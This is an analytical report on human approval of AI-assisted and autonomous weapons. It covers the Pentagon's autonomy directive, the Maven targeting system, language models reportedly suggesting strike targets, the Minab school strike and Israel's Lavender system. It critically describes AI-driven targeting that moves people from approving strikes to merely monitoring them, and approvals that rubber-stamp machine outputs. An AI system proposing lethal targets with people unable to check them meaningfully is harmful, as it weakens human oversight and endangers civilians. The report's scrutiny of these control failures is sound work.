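The directive doesn't specify which official decides whether a weapon needs the review, a gap that Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised. The armed services submit weapons that require it, and a working group advises them if they ask. Acquisition guidance should also require a written record when a weapon qualifies for an exemption. A programme manager who expects a long review has a reason to describe a drone as semi-autonomous to avoid it.

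### Six approvals from four officials

Before formal development, an autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretary of defence for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it needs approval again from the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman, and also from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Any of these four officials can stop the weapon by refusing approval.

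At the first stage, the officials review a design. They must verify that it lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment, and that the weapon will complete an attack within the time and area those commanders and operators intend. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from an operator. The design and the plan for using it must also account for risks to people and things that are not targets. The officials need to see a preliminary legal review and test plans that include an enemy trying to fool the weapon.

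At the second stage, the officials must verify that tests have assessed the weapon's reliability in realistic conditions, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and that trained operators can understand its controls. The weapon also needs a full legal review and a system for monitoring changes in its data and surroundings after fielding.

It is sensible to require approval twice, before development and before fielding. A design is cheap to change, but officials can learn little from it about how the weapon will perform. They can test a finished weapon, but only after years of spending. The definition of fielding is also usefully broad. It includes prototypes that forces put into operational use, so a service can't avoid the second approval by calling a weapon experimental and using it in combat.

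The officials must review a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Retraining an autonomous drone's vision model could therefore require six new approvals, whereas the Pentagon's software instruction doesn't require a particular person to approve retraining. The difficulty is judging whether a change is substantial. A drone trained on desert photographs and retrained for cities has probably changed enough to need another review. But a drone that receives a small update every week may never change substantially in any single week, even if it behaves quite differently by the end of the year.

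These officials do well on three of the six tests of an approver: authority, because they can refuse; information, because they see test results; and time, because they have far more than 45 seconds to decide. They are also separate from the service that wants the weapon, although they all work under a defence secretary who may want it too. Their competence depends heavily on the staff who examine the software for them.

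Outsiders can't easily judge how well the reviews work. Human Rights Watch reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was publicly known to have gone through the 2012 process, and that in January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. The services may have been avoiding autonomous designs or classifying them as exempt, or the reviews may have been secret. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the revision helped by turning a vague process into a clear procedure with a flowchart, but added no major new limits.

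In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review. The directive doesn't define urgency, set an expiry date or require a later review, so a waived weapon might never receive the approvals it skipped. The 2012 version expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 version drops that exclusion, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver doesn't cover, still requires the services to conduct legal reviews.

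### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central standard is that a weapon's design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Among other things, this means the controls must show operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. Operators must be able to switch functions on and off, and the services must certify their training.

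The phrase is undefined, so it leaves open how much judgment is appropriate, who exercises it, and when. A commander might exercise it by studying each target on a screen, or by deciding at 9 a.m. to send a drone that will attack something at noon. The second case resembles advance authority, except that software judges whether its conditions are met.

The case for this flexibility is that a single standard would fit few weapons. A missile crossing an empty stretch of sea towards a warship needs less supervision than a drone over a town. If a person had to approve every shot with five seconds and a blurred picture, the decisions could also be worse than those produced by a careful review of the weapon. Requiring that approval would also make a weapon useless wherever the enemy could jam its radio link.

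The objection to relying on this early approval is that officials in Washington can't know what will be beside the target. They may learn that a drone reliably recognises rocket launchers, but not that a bus will stop next to one on a particular afternoon. The commander who launches the drone knows more, but only about conditions at launch. This limit matters more the farther and longer the weapon may search. Conditions are much more likely to change during six hours over a district than during ten minutes over a bare hillside. The directive requires the time and area to match the commander's intentions, but sets no maximum for either.

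Testing can't fully replace judgment at the time of the attack, even when the tests go perfectly. If each test is independent and resembles combat, then

chance of passing every test = (1 − error rate)^number of tests.

Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target 1% of the time. It would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 300 tests without a mistake (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). If the armed forces then launched 5,000 of these drones, they should expect about 50 wrong attacks, all covered by the same six approvals. The error rate will probably be higher in combat than in the tests, because the enemy will look for ways to fool the software, and a trick that works on one drone is likely to work on every drone with the same model. The directive addresses this with monitoring after fielding, which could reveal such a fault only after some of the wrong attacks had happened.

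Anyone who authorises or operates an autonomous weapon must still follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The rules of engagement may require approval for a particular attack, but they are separate from the directive, and a commander can tighten or relax them without changing it.

### A drone that picks its own target

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Outlook India, a New York Times investigation found that people directed the drone towards the station and AI on board then selected the specific target. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators examined the wreckage and identified an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run AI models on board, and software that appeared to use visual recognition. They believe the drone aimed at propane tanks.

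This evidence is fairly good on what the drone could do but weaker on what happened that day, because the computer and its software don't by themselves show whether an operator had already marked the tanks. The assessment also comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, who are on one side of the war, and Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone selected targets autonomously.

Russia isn't subject to the Pentagon's directive, but the strike is a good test of its categories. Suppose an American unit had the same drone. If the operator selected the petrol station as the target and the software only chose where to hit it, the drone would arguably be semi-autonomous, because a person selected the individual target and the software supplied the final guidance. It would then need no senior review. If the operator instead sent the drone to a neighbourhood to look for fuel tanks, it would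 be autonomous, because "fuel tanks" is a class of objects, not a specific group. It would need all six approvals because it would be attacking, not defending.

The two cases differ in what the operator selected and what the designers intended, but the hardware, software and explosion could be identical. Commanders must not use an exempt weapon in a way that would require approval, so a unit with the first kind of permission couldn't lawfully take on the second kind of mission. However, an inspector examining the wreckage might be unable to tell which kind of mission the weapon had been used for.

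A video link and an abort button would not change the result, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. Some drones use on-board vision to keep going when jamming cuts their signal. The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed not to select new targets by themselves if they lost contact. The 2023 revision removed that requirement, but a drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed would still need review, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons excludes those with any autonomous mode.

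Suppose the drone has all six approvals and flies to the neighbourhood. The directive doesn't require anybody to approve the attack on the tanks. It also isn't obvious how other approval rules would apply. If a rule requires planners to refer a strike to a general when they expect civilian deaths, they need an estimate for a particular target, but there is no particular target until the drone finds one. They could estimate casualties for the whole neighbourhood, but that figure would be of little use for estimating casualties at a petrol station with customers at the pumps.

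According to Outlook India, Ukraine describes a different arrangement for its new interceptor drones, in which the operator selects the incoming drone and gives the order to engage. The interceptor then carries out the rest of the interception itself. Under the Pentagon's definitions, it would be semi-autonomous, even though software flies most of the mission.

### The revision due in September 2026

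In June 2026, NSPM-11 required the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days (by early September) and to review it every year after that. By early December there was no public sign of a new version. The Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it, but the latest public version is still the one from 2023, with the same categories and four officials.

The most important choice for the revision is whether to count targeting software as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that it should, because programs that combine sensor feeds, select targets and decide when to strike now do what the directive once expected the drone or missile to do. This would close the gap that left DiNapoli's three demonstration programs uncovered. But software companies change their products constantly, and every substantial change to an algorithm could require another review by the same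 officials. A narrower rule might cover only software that can send a weapon a target that no person selected.

The rest of the department is moving towards more autonomy. A targeting doctrine it approved in April but did not publish says that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. These statements can both be true, because the official was describing current practice. But the official's assurance goes further than the directive, which would allow officials to approve a weapon that selects and strikes targets autonomously.

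In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a 30 November memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. If the command does speed up adoption, the same four officials will probably have many more weapons to review.

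Weapons that shoot down drones often fall under the defensive exemption, so the ordinary safety and legal reviews matter more for them. In a September memo, reissued with corrections in November, Hegseth told officials to finish legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force in charge of counter-drone work. Recording refusals is good practice, and commanders face real danger while they wait. But a tired reviewer will tend to approve if only refusals require a signed explanation.

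Congress has so far taken only limited steps. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* deals with notification when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements, which should make it harder to use the waiver quietly. It also adds provisions on legal reviews to an earlier law on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a robotics command with its own budget in its draft defence bill, a provision that National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* compares to Hegseth's plan. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials in September, worried that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that faulty operations may have resulted. None of these measures would make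 human approval of an attack a legal requirement, and the department can rewrite the rule without a vote as long as it exists only in a directive.

### What auditors found inside AI projects

The directive's safeguards depend on ordinary project teams to write requirements, test software and monitor it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, six principles from a 2021 memo. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment.

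Ten projects are too few to support a percentage for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The tenets are guidance, so the four projects had not necessarily broken a rule. Most teams had taken at least first steps. The answers on monitoring are more troubling, although not all ten projects were weapons, let alone autonomous ones. Officials must not field an autonomous weapon that needs senior review until a monitoring system is in place. Under secretaries and other officials will rely on project teams to tell them whether it is, which teams can't do if they don't know.

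The GAO also found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps to teach staff about the guidelines, had filled only three of the ten posts it had been allowed since 2023. The department was unlikely to fill the others. It accepted the GAO's recommendations to address the shortage and clarify the oversight office's duties, but had not carried them out by 22 October. In January, Hegseth had said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That view is defensible for a logistics program that staff can correct later, but much harder to defend for a weapon whose approvers won't be there when it fires.

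### Britain and the United Nations talks

Britain's standard is "appropriate human oversight", set out in Joint Service Publication 936, a Ministry of Defence rulebook. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, sets it beside the American wording and NATO's principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". It adds that wider British doctrine refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Oversight can mean just watching a weapon, while judgment suggests making a decision and control suggests being able to change what happens. But every version relies on "appropriate", and the operator of the drone in the petrol station example could not tell from any of them whether to approve the tanks before it attacked.

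International talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have focused on whether there are some weapons that no one should be allowed to approve. In September 2026, governments agreed on basic elements for a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or designed to target people, and strictly limits the rest. India has argued against a blanket ban and for rules on how countries use the weapons, while China has supported negotiations. Others think existing humanitarian law and national safeguards are enough.

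Governments went into the convention's review conference in Geneva, scheduled for 16–20 November, without consensus on the form or scope of a binding agreement. Outlook India described the meeting beforehand as a significant opportunity but not a guaranteed deadline for a treaty. Agreement is hard to reach partly because the convention's members decide by consensus, so one government can hold up the rest.

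The ICRC's proposal would change the American system considerably. The directive contains no ban, so the right officials can approve an autonomous weapon designed to hunt people. A treaty like this one would remove that power. It would have less effect on cases like Zaporizhzhia. A drone that looks for propane tanks is designed to target objects, so it would be banned only if its behaviour were unpredictable. Otherwise it would fall under the treaty's limits, which would have to specify whether a person must check who is standing next to the tanks.

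## Target nomination and strike approval in the United States military

Approval for each attack comes from the joint targeting process, which American forces use to choose what to attack, when and with which weapon. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require anyone to approve each attack. The military revised its rules for joint targeting in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but the latest public edition is still the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018).

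In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of AI. One of them was a primary school, where more than 150 people died.

### From a database entry to an order to attack

Suppose the target is a foreign naval compound that American intelligence staff first catalogued ten years ago. Regional commands keep databases of such places long before any war. Analysts and targeteers (staff who specialise in selecting targets) build an electronic folder on the compound, covering its location, what it does for the enemy, how an attack could damage it and how close civilians are. Under *JP 3-60*, a target is fully developed when there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it. Intelligence staff also vet the folder, checking that its contents are accurate.

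Next, a component commander, who leads the air, land or naval part of the force, nominates the compound. It then goes through validation, a check that attacking it would serve the operation's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A compound that passes goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted list if forces may attack it only under certain conditions, such as sparing a pier they want to use later. A separate no-strike list contains protected places such as hospitals and schools, but it protects them only if someone has recorded what they are.

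The joint force commander, who leads the whole operation, then approves a prioritised list of targets, and one approval can cover many entries. The commander may delegate both target validation and approval of the list in guidance that outsiders rarely see, so readers can't tell from the doctrine alone who approved a particular target.

Planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law but doesn't approve the strike. Before the holder of target engagement authority orders the attack, someone must positively identify the target, which means being reasonably certain that it is the military target the commander approved. A pilot may be able to see the target, but the crew of a ship firing a cruise missile at fixed coordinates can't, so they depend on the target folder.

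| Step | Who is responsible | What they vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Development and vetting | Analysts and targeteers | The compound is what the folder describes |
| Nomination | Component commander | Attacking it would help the operation |
| Validation | Joint force commander or delegate | It fits the objectives, the law and the rules of engagement |
| Prioritised list | Joint force commander or delegate | Forces should attack it in this period |
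| Collateral damage estimate | Trained planners | The civilian harm to expect from the chosen weapon |
| Legal advice | Staff judge advocate | The planned attack appears lawful |
| Positive identification | Whoever controls the weapon or sensor | This is the approved target |
| Order to attack | Holder of target engagement authority | Forces should attack now |

The doctrine assigns these jobs to posts and staffs but does not require a signature for every step. Commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances.

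The number of review steps makes the process look safer than it is. If six reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing that half of the compound had become a school, all six would miss it only about 1.6% of the time (0.5^6). But if the last five rely only on the folder, they can't notice a change that isn't recorded there. Only the first reviewer can then catch the error, so it gets through half the time.

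### When a more senior person must decide

Some targets need approval from the president or the defence secretary. *JP 3-60* calls these "sensitive" targets and gives four typical reasons: a high probability of harm to civilians, political or diplomatic trouble, environmental danger such as a chemical release, and public anger. Regional commanders normally set the exact criteria in their plans, orders or rules of engagement, so the level of expected deaths at which a strike needs this approval can differ between operations.

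Suppose the orders for the imaginary coast let a one-star general approve strikes likely to kill up to five civilians, and require a four-star general's approval for any likely to kill more. A strike on the compound would need the four-star general's approval because there is a school with 150 pupils inside, but only if the planners knew about the school.

The political criteria depend less on an accurate forecast. If the orders require higher-level approval for every target within ten kilometres of a neighbouring country's border, a planner can apply the rule with a map, even if he is wrong about who is inside the building.

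### Planned targets and targets that appear suddenly

The compound is a planned target. Staff know about it beforehand and can schedule the attack, or prepare it and wait for the right moment. *JP 3-60* calls this deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting is for targets that appear during current operations, usually within the next 24 hours, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel. Staff must find, fix, track, target, engage and assess the launcher, which may be about to fire or disappear. The same general standards apply to both kinds of targeting, but in dynamic targeting staff may know much less about the target before they attack.

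Commanders save time by making some decisions in advance. The joint force commander can designate mobile missile launchers as "time-sensitive" targets and specify how much risk to accept when attacking them. This works much like advance authority, because the staff on duty then mainly judge whether the vehicle on the screen fits the description. But a target can be both time-sensitive and "sensitive". The doctrine's example is a ballistic missile site where the expected collateral damage exceeds the limit, so the strike is urgent but needs approval in Washington.

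A government that chooses when a war starts can't use a lack of planning time as an excuse for rushing deliberate targeting. In NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, Laurie Blank, a special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office from 2022 to 2024, said that rushing to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as responding to an attack without time to plan.

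### What Maven does

Palantir's Maven software now performs much of the work between the first intelligence reports and the final reviews. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with officials, describes a system that combines more than 150 kinds of data. In past conflicts, staff spent hours listing proposed targets and assessing how each fitted the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven also helped to choose weapons. Maven therefore contributes to several rows of the table, but Defense One notes that Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

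Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who found that Maven supported the 2019 American operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. According to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, officials first confirmed Maven's use in specific strikes in February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

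Large language models are a newer addition. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, while Anthropic was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. A Pentagon official swore in a June court filing that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. These accounts leave unclear how much the models influenced the people approving strikes. A model that summarises intelligence reports has much less influence over an approver than one that ranks targets, and "contributed to workflows" could describe either.

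The public evidence on Maven's accuracy is limited and old. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its rate fell to about 30% in snow. The software has changed a lot since then. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed early uses of the technology in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction, with no evidence that it had reduced harm. This weakens the common claim that AI has already made targeting safer for civilians, but it doesn't prove that Maven caused the rise, since the number and type of strikes also affect civilian harm.

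### 72 seconds for each decision

In 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, an early user of Maven. The corps wanted a targeting cell of about 20 people to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour. By the review-time formula, each decision would get

3,600 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 72 seconds.

Each decision would get an average of 72 seconds only if all 20 people could approve targets and did nothing else. If only five of them had the authority, the average would fall to 18 seconds. Some decisions would be easy, such as dismissing an obvious farm truck, and would leave more time for the hard ones. Still, 72 seconds is not enough to open a folder, check the date of the imagery and look for signs of civilians.

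This was a goal in 2024, and no one has publicly confirmed that any unit has reached it. The campaign against Iran averaged about 42 targets an hour on its first day (1,000 ÷ 24). That is far below the corps's goal, though Just Security puts that rate at ten times what the military could process before Maven.

War on the Rocks divides the same 24 hours by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds per targeting decision. This figure is misleading because it treats the American military as a single approver who started work when the war did. If ten officers had shared the targets, each decision would have had more than 14 minutes, and staff had prepared many of the targets before the first strike. A sound estimate would need the number of approvers and the hours they spent on the list, which the Pentagon hasn't published. Better evidence of haste comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's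 investigation, who told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first day had shortened the time for finalising targets.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times article reports two missiles, while an earlier legal analysis on Just Security reports three strikes on the compound. The analysis says that the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room after the first strike, and that the second strike hit the room directly.

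The site had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. By 2016 or 2017, a wall separated the school from the base. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 show bright paint, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff loaded it into Maven seven years later.

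The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used imagery that was seven years old and did not show the school. Judging by the commercial pictures, however, an image from 2019 should have shown the wall and the playground. The image may have been too coarse or older than reported, or nobody may have looked at it closely. Only the last would be the reviewers' failure rather than that of the people who supplied the imagery.

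After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to map where civilians live and suggest safer ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut these teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. It is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school and caught the mistake.

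Counts of the dead differ, and the later ones are lower. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175, while Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, gave at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. The prosecutor in Minab announced 156 deaths on 9 April, including 120 pupils, and UN investigators cited his figures in September, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran*. Drop Site News interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers and also counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The later figures are probably more reliable because families and officials had had time to identify the victims.

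### AI's part in the strike

People, not AI, classified the site years earlier, and other people failed to correct the entry. The school went into Maven with that classification and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir's spokesperson denied that the company is responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software had caused the error.

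If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, which software can cause while working exactly as its maker intended.

Several accounts blame people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relied on unnamed sources and appeared in March, before most of the details were public. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the decision with AI's help, according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*. This was his opinion, not the finding of an investigation. Lawfare argues that the Defense Department is at fault, not the inclusion of AI as such. These accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's, because a human can make the final decision and still rely too much on software.

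The accounts differ more seriously on what commanders knew. Just Security mentions reporting that they bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike, while Bloomberg reports that the analyst's note never reached the database that informs targeting. If commanders did see warnings, they chose to go ahead anyway, and better software would have made little difference.

Much else remains unknown, including whether Claude or any other model ranked the school or summarised its file. The published accounts don't name the officer who approved it as a target or give the time that officer spent on it. Without the officer's identity and the record, it is impossible to tell which of the six tests the officer failed, or whether they had any real chance of passing.

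### An unpublished investigation

By early March a preliminary American review had found that the United States was probably responsible for the Iran school strike. A full investigation began that month, and officials say it has been nearly complete for several months. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the investigation and promised Congress transparency in May. In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers meant to hold back the investigation's report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The elections took place on 3 November, and there has been no public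 sign of the report since.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They wrote that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that this "went beyond negligence".

On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target. They also asked, in words quoted by Common Dreams, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" The Pentagon declined to answer publicly, citing the investigation. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completion. That leaves a loophole, because the 30 days don't start until the investigation ends, and the Pentagon still describes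 it as ongoing.

At the hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses went beyond Minab and told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told the news site NOTUS that he was confident there was a human in the loop during strikes (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*). He may well be right, but the witnesses questioned whether human approval is enough.

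Senators introduced several bills on military AI in May and June. Nearly all require some form of human control, and some go further. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs. Elissa Slotkin's would require proof that AI systems used in applying force make no more errors than trained operators. Just Security's review of the bills finds that they don't specify how much time, information and independence (three of the six tests of an approver) a human needs for the check to work.

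### The doctrine revised in April 2026

The unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 has a new chapter on the future of targeting. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the chapter describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

That would move people from approving actions ("in the loop") to supervising them ("on the loop"), so an action might go ahead even if a distracted officer never responded. The passages Bloomberg quotes from the chapter don't specify which actions it means. Letting an AI start a search for better imagery on its own would be harmless and possibly useful. But if it could start attacks, they would go ahead unless someone stopped them, instead of needing a person's approval first.

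The document also warns that relying exclusively on AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas". It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. It tells the military not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". Whatever tool they use, commanders remain responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their areas and for following the law of war and the rules of engagement.

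If an AI system starts 200 actions an hour while one officer monitors, the officer has an average of 18 seconds to assess and stop each one, yet the commander is responsible for all 200. The doctrine would be fairer and safer if it limited how many actions one person may monitor.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that it "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision". A spokesperson for the Joint Staff, which advises the Pentagon's leaders, said the doctrine's revision came out of a multi-year process that drew on exercises and war games. The revision also gave more attention to reducing civilian harm, although by then the department had dismantled most of the teams that did that work.

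The Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting on the day of Bloomberg's report. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

### Reserving some judgments for people

A War on the Rocks article proposes that allied governments agree on which judgments must remain human before they fully integrate AI systems. It draws on British targeting practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. In the article's example, intelligence staff find an enemy commander in a compound close to an important cultural site. The strike would be lawful, but he is in secret contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire, and he is about to leave. No formula can weigh his death against the collapse of the talks,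 so a person should decide and answer for the result.

The proposal would work well for cases like this, where everyone can see that the decision requires judgment. It would also give officers a clear decision category, which the public text of the president's 2026 memorandum on AI lacks. But it would not have saved the school in Minab if the approver had seen only a naval facility on the list for the first day of a war. The important judgment there was a factual one about what the building was being used for at the time.

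For planned targets, governments could also require a named analyst to examine recent imagery and attest to the site's current use before the target is validated. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 targets would take 250 hours of work, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts. This is a modest delay for a government that chooses when to attack. There would rarely be time for this check when a missile launcher has just appeared, so the rule would need an exception for dynamic targets.

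The article also proposes using AI as a "red team" to generate arguments against each recommendation. This might help an approver with little time if the red team AI can use sources other than those behind the recommendation. A second model using the same outdated entry would probably also have identified the school as a naval facility.

### Checking targets against public maps

Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help, for example by checking targets against public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for people to review. A public map is separate from the military's database, so it could reveal a mistake that every reader of the folder would miss. The school operated openly, and commercial imagery showed it clearly. If a map had labelled it, even a simple program could have flagged the site.

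The check would also save time, because people would only have to examine the mismatches. If it flagged 5% of 1,000 targets and each flag took ten minutes to resolve, the work would take a little over eight hours. Palantir has since given Maven a similar feature, which re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies, but there are no public figures on how many it misses.

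Maps have obvious gaps, especially around military bases in closed countries. An enemy could also label a barracks as a kindergarten, so a flag should lead to a review, not automatically remove the target from the list. Less obviously, a clean result could make people less careful. If the check caught nine out of ten schools wrongly listed as targets, the tenth would reach the approver apparently cleared. Some Central Command staff already seem to have treated the lack of a warning from Maven as clearance.

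A flag should also prevent anyone from ordering the strike until someone other than the officer who nominated the target has cleared the flag and recorded the reason. If commanders did bypass warnings before Minab, an alert they could click past would not have protected the school.

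## Israel's approval of AI-generated targets in Gaza

The war in Gaza began after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. According to Israeli intelligence officers, software marked thousands of people in Gaza as targets, and the army told its officers how little they needed to check before approving each one. Most public information about the approvals comes from journalists' interviews with anonymous soldiers, and the Israeli military denies much of it.

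### What Lavender and the Gospel did

Lavender rated people, while the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposed buildings as targets. The fullest account of Lavender is *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham that the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine published in April 2024 with its sister site, Local Call. His sources were six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets.

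They said the army gave Lavender data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, from which it learned what those people had in common. It then looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of suspicious features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

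The army chose the score above which a person became a potential target. Four sources said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said this was the peak and that the number depended on where the army set the threshold. On days when officers ran out of targets, they lowered it. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software also began to mark police and civil defence workers. This may be partly due to the training data, which another source said included staff of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants.

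The Gospel combined intelligence from many sources and recommended places to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants. In +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, a soldier from the unit that prepared such targets said staff worked from a checklist and had no time to study each target. The file for a home included the number of civilians likely to die. When the general directive was "Collateral Damage 5", officers were authorized in advance to strike any target whose file listed five or fewer likely civilian deaths.

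Another program, called Where's Daddy?, tracked people whom Lavender had marked and alerted an officer when they came home. One source told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The decision seemed serious to him in retrospect, but nobody senior had to approve it.

### The 20-second approval

In earlier wars, an officer seeking to have someone killed at home had to cross-check evidence that the person was a senior militant, find his address and confirm that he was there. After 7 October, the army made members of Hamas's military wing of any rank targets, and this procedure was too slow for tens of thousands of people.

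The sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone.

For suspected junior militants, the one remaining check was whether the target was a man. A woman's voice on the phone meant that Lavender had probably made a mistake, because the military wings have no women. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He felt he contributed nothing as a human except "a stamp of approval". A strike still required an examination of expected civilian deaths.

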